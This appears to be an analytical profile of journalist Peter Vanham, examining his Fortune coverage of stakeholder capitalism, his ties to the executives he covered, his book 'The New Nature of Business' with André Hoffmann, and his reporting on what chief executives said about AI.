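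His only evidence on that point was a lunch conversation in Lausanne with David Bach, the incoming dean of the business school IMD, who was still optimistic. Bach said the movement had taken two steps forward and one back, and he expected companies to keep acting on issues that were material to them. Vanham agreed, though he thought the time for loudly professing the doctrine was over. The column included some criticism, reporting that many self-declared stakeholder companies had laid off thousands of employees and raised prices once the post-pandemic boom ended. But Vanham asked no opponent of the doctrine for a view, and readers who didn't know about the book had no reason to notice the omission.

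Several executives he covered also had ties to his books or his earlier career. Brian Moynihan of Bank of America had endorsed "Stakeholder Capitalism", and two years later a headline on Vanham's Impact Report called him "the king of stakeholder capitalism". In December 2022, CEO Daily presented Nestlé's investment in wartime Ukraine as a lesson in living up to one's beliefs. Below the text was a photograph of Nestlé's chairman, Paul Bulcke, whose interview had led to Vanham's first book. In the 2024 series, Vanham interviewed Christophe De Vusser, the new head of Bain, where Vanham had started his career. These ties needed disclosure as much as the Forum job did, and it is not clear that readers always got it. Vanham's September 2024 article with André Hoffmann, the co-author of his latest book, is different because Hoffmann shared the byline.

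He also returned to the same people. He accompanied Brodin at Davos in January 2024, interviewed him in June, and wrote more articles about him that November and in September and October 2025. Any journalist who needs continued access to a chief executive has a reason to write favorably about them, whatever the journalist's previous job was.

The business model raises a larger problem than any single tie. Fortune's *Impact Initiative Overview 2023* (2023), a brochure for prospective members and sponsors, lists Vanham's newsletter as a benefit of membership and includes the promise that "Members will be highlighted on Fortune.com". The companies he was supposed to assess could therefore also be customers of the community he headed. This doesn't prove that he favoured them, but a newspaper would normally keep the two jobs separate.

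In the same farewell issue, Barrett wrote that Fortune had "championed rigorously" stakeholder capitalism and that the newsletter and the Initiative were "dedicated to promoting" it. He mentioned Vanham's Forum job and book, evidently as qualifications. Vanham told him that the newsletter's "underlying belief" was that business should do more for society than serve shareholders.

I think this largely answers the charge of hidden bias, at least for regular readers, because the Impact Report openly supported a cause. But that openness doesn't make the reporting more reliable. Journalists who look for winning ESG strategies will find companies where ESG worked, just as an author who interviews CEOs for a book will find people who became CEOs.

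### Where does he work now?

Vanham seems to have stopped writing for Fortune at the end of 2025. His output had dropped from 67 articles in 2024 to 15 in 2025. His last newsletter column is from 3 September 2025. His last article, from 17 December, is an exclusive about the airport shop operator Avolta opening duty-free stores in mainland China. His author page had nothing newer in the summer of 2026. In late November it still described him as editorial director, but the older articles had not moved down the list since August, as they would have if he had published more.

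The speaker note from Building Bridges is weak evidence that Vanham has left Fortune. Its phrase "most recently served" suggests that he has, but it also lists Fortune as his current affiliation. Although the conference website advertises the 2026 event, the note is undated and omits "The New Nature of Business", his 2024 book with Hoffmann. It may date from before the book came out, when he was certainly still at Fortune.

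ITU's speaker note lists Vanham's company as The Cercle and his profession as "Founder & Editor in Chief", although the biography above those details still has him working at Fortune. He most likely updated the form and reused an old biography, but he could also have started the venture while still employed there. The note gives no launch date or description of The Cercle, and no website or announcement has turned up. The title of editor in chief implies a publication. *Cercle* is French for a circle or club, so The Cercle may also have members, like the communities he ran at Fortune, but that is a guess from the name.

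He is also pursuing an executive PhD at ESCP Business School in Paris, according to the ITU note. Both speaker notes list an executive master's degree in management research from the same school. Neither note gives the subject of his thesis.

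## What has he argued about business and AI since 2022?

Vanham was a committed defender of stakeholder capitalism when he joined Fortune, but his columns there were less confident. In October 2021, while still at the Forum, he replied to Vivek Ramaswamy, whose book *Woke, Inc.* treats corporate America's interest in social justice as a scam. In *Why the conservative case against stakeholder capitalism is faulty* (Vanham, 2021), he saw growing support for stakeholder capitalism among companies and accused Ramaswamy of confusing it with "woke" politics.

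### From stakeholders back to shareholders

The rescue of Credit Suisse prompted one of Vanham's columns. The bank nearly went bankrupt in March 2023, and the Swiss government pushed it into a merger with UBS, which brought back Sergio Ermotti as chief executive to replace Ralph Hamers. Both men said they were acting in the interests of the bank's stakeholders. Vanham called Markus Diem Meier, editor-in-chief of his old paper Handelszeitung, who told him that the only stakeholder that mattered was the Swiss government. Ermotti, who is Swiss, could calm the lawmakers in Bern, who were already looking into new laws for the financial sector.

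In *'Stakeholderism' is a reaction to rising statism* (Vanham and Fordyce, 2023), Vanham generalized this, arguing that governments were again picking the economy's winners and losers and that a commitment to stakeholders "may really be a way" for executives to limit that power. The headline states this without the "may". His evidence was one appointment and one editor's reading of it, and Ermotti may only have wanted to be polite to the state that had arranged his bank's merger.

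Opponents of stakeholder capitalism were also making a similar claim. The journalist Peter Goodman had accused it of pre-empting regulation, as Fortune reported in *Stakeholder capitalism is under attack from both the right and the left* (Meyer and Murray, 2022). If executives adopt the doctrine to avoid regulation, they can drop it once that threat passes. Vanham wrote only that the trend put stakeholder capitalism "in a different light".

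Eleven months later, in *This proxy season, watch for signs of shareholder, not stakeholder, primacy* (Vanham, 2024), he wrote that he had historically favoured stakeholder capitalism but was now "intrigued" by shareholder primacy, at least as a tactic. The idea came from Shareholder Commons, an American campaign group. Someone who owns a slice of the whole stock market depends more on the whole economy than on any single company, and should therefore vote against a company that raises its own profits by harming everyone else's. BlackRock was about to let many of its retail investors vote, which could give the idea a chance.

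The group's main example was a living wage at retailers such as Walmart and Walgreens. Higher pay would cut the retailers' profits, but workers would spend the money, and other companies in the portfolio would gain. Vanham thought this "at least partially true". He pointed out that listed companies account for about a fifth of American employment and that their market value is 150 to 200 percent of GDP.

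Those figures don't show that investors would gain overall. Suppose retailers raise pay by $1 billion and workers spend all of it at listed companies that keep ten cents of each dollar as profit. Shareholders give up $1 billion and get back $100 million. Later rounds of spending would return some more, but part of the money in each round goes to taxes, savings, imports and unlisted companies. The argument works better for pollution, because emissions can cost the rest of a portfolio more than the polluter gains, whereas a wage rise mostly moves money from owners to workers.

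Vanham also accepted that the approach was somewhat Machiavellian. He told readers that he had written "Stakeholder Capitalism" with Schwab, but left this out three months later when he wrote about Schwab's departure.

The tactic depends on investors voting together, and their votes have since become harder to predict. *2026 Proxy Season Trends*, by Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, describes a fracturing of shareholder voting blocs. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm, with more than $7 trillion in client assets, had dropped the two big firms that advise investors how to vote and would rely on an internal AI-driven system instead. BlackRock, by contrast, had passed some votes to savers.

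In their May 2024 column on the expected departures of Schwab and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, Vanham and Gordon give a history of the movement that fits Vanham's suspicion about UBS. They write that the movement started in earnest in 2019, when the Business Roundtable, then chaired by Dimon, faced demands for reform from the Democratic presidential hopefuls Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders. (Schwab dates his own theory to 1971.) Ramaswamy and other conservatives then attacked the doctrine "with some effect", the Roundtable stopped celebrating its pledge, and the Forum removed ESG from most of its 2023 agenda.

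Independent reporting supports his account of the Forum. Semafor reported that the Forum's leaders edged the 2024 meeting away from stakeholder capitalism after a group of chief executives, including former PayPal chief Dan Schulman, privately warned Schwab that the Forum had moved too far left. The succession has been slower than the column suggested. Schwab has gone, but Dimon, who had only hinted at retirement, was still running JPMorgan in January 2026. In November 2024, the management scholar R. Edward Freeman added BlackRock's Larry Fink to the list and asked who would champion stakeholder capitalism after them, in *With stakeholder capitalism pioneers Schwab, Dimon, and Fink nearing retirement* (Freeman, 2024).

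### *The New Nature of Business*

Vanham was more hopeful in his book with André Hoffmann, which he had proposed while still working for Schwab. Hoffmann is vice-chair of the Swiss drug company Roche and a great-grandson of its founder. By the time the revised edition came out, he was also interim co-chair of the Forum.

Hoffmann and Vanham (2024), in *The New Nature of Business*, want companies to pursue sustainable prosperity, their term for business success that also preserves nature and society. Companies depend on natural capital (such as clean water and a stable climate), social capital (the trust and ties between people) and human capital (people's health and skills). Ordinary accounts leave out most of this capital, so a company can use it up and still report a profit.

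Hoffmann's remedy is to put nature on the balance sheet. *Why a new nature of business is needed for sustainable prosperity* (Binder, 2024) quotes him as saying at the launch, "Accountants are going to save the planet." His proposal is more concrete than the diagram in "Stakeholder Capitalism", since a manager could compare what a factory earns with what it depletes. To make that comparison, someone still has to put a price on natural resources such as rivers.

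Roche is the main case. In the introduction, Hoffmann recalls how the company's chairman summoned him to Basel in 2003. Novartis, the rival across the Rhine, had bought the voting shares of a large minority shareholder and now wanted the family's. Hoffmann feared that a merger would concentrate the market and disrupt the workforce. One Roche executive used to say that bread is better in a town with two bakers. But the family also wanted to keep control, which was another reason not to sell, so the story can't show how much the town or the workers mattered.

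Hoffmann's other example is Roche's cleanup of the Rhine in Basel, which cost the company more than 100 million Swiss francs and hurt short-term profits. He says it paid off because other firms now face greater pressure and higher costs. He gave no figure for what Roche would have paid had it waited, which one would need to check his claim.

These judgements about Roche also come from Hoffmann, a director of the company and a member of the family that controls it. Vanham is a journalist, but here he wrote with Hoffmann rather than scrutinising him. Readers can easily see the connection, but that doesn't make the case any stronger.

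The early praise also came from people with ties to the book or to Hoffmann. Binder, who wrote favourably about the launch, had moderated its panel. One panellist, Nollaig Forrest, was sustainability chief at the cement company Holcim, another of the book's examples. She said that low-carbon concrete made up 28 percent of Holcim's ready-mix sales, above its 2025 target of 25 percent, and that recycling demolition waste was one of its most profitable lines. The endorsers include the dean of INSEAD, the business school where Hoffmann and his wife founded an institute.

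### Did Harley-Davidson stay the course?

Harley-Davidson is a harder test than Roche or IKEA because it has no controlling owner. A family controls Roche, and a foundation owns the group that runs most IKEA stores. Jochen Zeitz took over Harley-Davidson in 2020. He invested in electric motorcycles and spun them off as LiveWire in 2022. He also invited all employees to become shareholders, and he adopted the slogan "United We Ride" partly to attract new kinds of customer.

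In the summer of 2024 Robby Starbuck, a conservative social media campaigner, accused Harley of a "total commitment to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and urged his followers to denounce the company, which thousands did. Harley replied that it was saddened by the negativity and that it supported inclusion but had no DEI function. Several news outlets took this as a surrender.

Hoffmann and Vanham disagree in the preface to the revised edition, dated November 2025. They rely on Zeitz, who told them, "We haven't really changed anything." He said Harley had replaced some divisive language with clearer, unifying words and otherwise carried on. Electric motorcycles had advanced more slowly than he expected, and he said the company would adapt and cut back where that was smart. Hoffmann and Vanham conclude that leaders need humility and the courage to stick to their beliefs.

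This is a generous account. In its August 2024 public statement, Harley also said that it no longer had spending goals for diverse suppliers, which changed its policy rather than its wording. Hoffmann and Vanham leave that out, and the preface quotes no employees, dealers or riders. It is unclear what would count as changing course if rewording one policy and trimming another do not.

The preface also contains evidence against its own advice. It opens by describing how banks and asset managers abandoned joint net-zero commitments and the UN-backed Net Zero Banking Alliance ceased to exist. It adds that American institutions cut back diversity work while their government tried to eliminate it, and that more large European companies lobbied to weaken sustainability rules. Zeitz's principle is that what is good for people and the planet is good for business. If that were generally true, companies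 that care only about profit would have had a reason to stay, and staying would not have taken much courage.

A more likely explanation is that the business case depended partly on politics. A diversity programme that pleased customers and investors in 2020 could bring a boycott in 2024. Some of the companies that retreated were probably acting in their own interest, so telling them that sustainability pays won't bring them back. Courage might bring them back, but Hoffmann and Vanham would then have to admit that doing the right thing sometimes costs money.

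Their IKEA example has a similar weakness. Jesper Brodin left at the end of 2025 after eight years running the retail business, and revenue and profit fell in his last year. He told Vanham that IKEA's shift towards sustainability had reached a "point of no return". His successor, Juvencio Maeztu, promised not to change the strategy, as one would expect from an incoming chief executive speaking beside the outgoing one.

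Brodin also cited the UN Global Compact, a network for companies that commit to sustainable development, as evidence about business in general. It had a record 23,000 members, and 99 percent of its chief executives said they meant to keep or strengthen their commitments. But the survey covered only executives whose companies had already signed up, so it isn't evidence about the banks that left.

Hoffmann and Vanham praised Zeitz and Brodin for constancy as both men were leaving their companies. Zeitz was leaving for his wildlife conservancy in Kenya, and Brodin was Sweden's candidate to head the UN refugee agency. Hoffmann and Vanham called Brodin "our Swedish friend" and hoped he would get the job. Vanham had covered the candidacy for Fortune a month earlier, in an article listed on his author page. The job went to Barham Salih, a former president of Iraq.

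### What executives told him about AI

Much of Vanham's writing on AI reports what chief executives said about their own companies. In June 2025 he spoke to Nicolas Hieronimus of L'Oréal for *L’Oréal’s CEO is betting on radical innovation in the age of AI* (Vanham, 2025). Hieronimus said AI let the company scan hundreds of new molecules a year, whereas one used to take months. He gave the example of Melasyl, an ingredient in a serum for dark spots. L'Oréal had credited Melasyl to 18 years of research in its launch publicity, so AI can explain only part of its development.

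Hieronimus also said that more than 100,000 people had used Beauty Genius, an AI agent that recommends products, and that loyal customers buy up to eight times as much as others. These figures don't show that the agent made anyone loyal, since customers who were already keen may be the ones who try it. Vanham himself called L'Oréal "squarely in the innovation business" and linked the interview to Fortune's new ranking of innovative European companies, which L'Oréal topped. A year later L'Oréal came sixth, and its innovation chief told Fortune (2026) that AI is "fantastic for old companies".

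Vanham's interviews with the heads of Syngenta, Bain and SAP appeared in August 2024 in his series on how chief executives work. He asked much the same questions each time and left little room for follow-up. In *Syngenta CEO Jeff Rowe is incorporating AI* (Vanham, 2024), Rowe said that every one of the agricultural company's research projects for new active ingredients used machine learning, which shows how widely Syngenta uses it but not how many better products resulted. Rowe also wanted "more innovation and less regulation" for farming. Vanham introduced him with a warning about the company's Chinese state ownership and the controversy over its fertilisers, though the disputes around Syngenta mostly concern pesticides.

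Bain's new head, Christophe De Vusser, made the most specific claims about work. In *New Bain global managing partner predicts what it will take* (Vanham and Gordon, 2024), a newsletter published six weeks before his interview for the series, he said that AI had already changed 20 to 25 percent of the consultancy's work and would soon reach 50 percent. Junior consultants no longer made charts by hand, and Bain was hiring data scientists and engineers. He expected the real "tipping point" to come later, when AI could change entire work processes or even replace people with robots, but he gave no date.

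Vanham pushed back a little, observing that consultants make their predictions come true by working with the companies they advise, and noting Bain's partnership with OpenAI. When De Vusser said that advice on AI and related technology drove 30 percent of Bain's business, Vanham wrote that this sounded like a tipping point to him. But that figure reflects demand for advice, and clients can buy a lot of advice about AI before their own work changes much.

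He interviewed De Vusser again for *Christophe De Vusser is the first European to lead American giant Bain* (Vanham, 2024). This time De Vusser said that AI tools let him finish projects with less input from colleagues. He also acknowledged the risks and welcomed regulation. Vanham told readers in both articles that he had once worked at Bain, and joked that AI would not lure him back.

Vanham was least critical with Christian Klein of SAP, the German software company. In *How CEO Christian Klein spearheaded SAP’s seismic shift to a cloud company* (Vanham, 2024), Klein called business AI combined with the cloud probably the biggest opportunity for the world economy since the internet. He also wanted the EU to replace 27 sets of national digital rules with one. Vanham wrote that "Klein is right" to say European business should reinvent itself, because many of the continent's largest companies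 were stuck in the past.

The interview does not discuss SAP's own employees. According to IMD, SAP reorganised to gain efficiencies from AI and streamlined about 8 percent of its workforce, while also paying for retraining. It had announced the restructuring that January, seven months before the interview appeared. Vanham had written that new technology should serve workers as well as owners, so the restructuring was the obvious thing to ask about. Klein was still making large claims in January 2026, when he told Fortune (2026) that AI agents would help one consumer goods company optimise its inventory by 20 percent, although SAP was still building that system.

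### His own statements on AI

Vanham gave his own views most directly in two newsletters from the same week of April 2023. In *U.S. inaction on A.I. regulation leaves the EU to take the lead* (Vanham and Fordyce, 2023), he found "remarkably little regulation" in progress in America, where the main initiative was a voluntary framework for managing risk. He expected the EU's AI Act, which would ban some uses and require prior approval for others, to shape regulation worldwide, as earlier European rules had. He reported that Microsoft and Google were lobbying hard over whether general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT should count as high-risk. He attributed the warning that regulation might entrench the biggest firms to Sampsa Samila, a professor at IESE Business School.

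He correctly predicted that Europe would legislate first, but he was much too optimistic about the timing, expecting the EU AI Act to be operational by the end of 2023. It entered into force in August 2024, and a later amendment postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

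Two days later he published an interview with Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Yang told him that companies could not trust AI, that it could replace two million American call-centre workers, and that governments should provide safeguards because companies exist to create shareholder value. At the end of *‘You can’t trust A.I.’* (Vanham, 2023), Vanham agreed that companies with AI would probably outcompete those without it. He wrote that Yang's views made him "more eager to try it out—cautiously". He also pointed readers to guidance on the European and American rules and asked for examples of responsible use.

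Vanham did not say whether he supported the pause, and he did not address Yang's remark about shareholder value, which contradicts the central claim of "Stakeholder Capitalism". His reaction illustrates the problem Yang raised, since a company that expects its rivals to gain an advantage from AI has a reason to adopt it even if it shares the worries. The ITU speaker note that names him as founder of The Cercle lists no session or AI topic.
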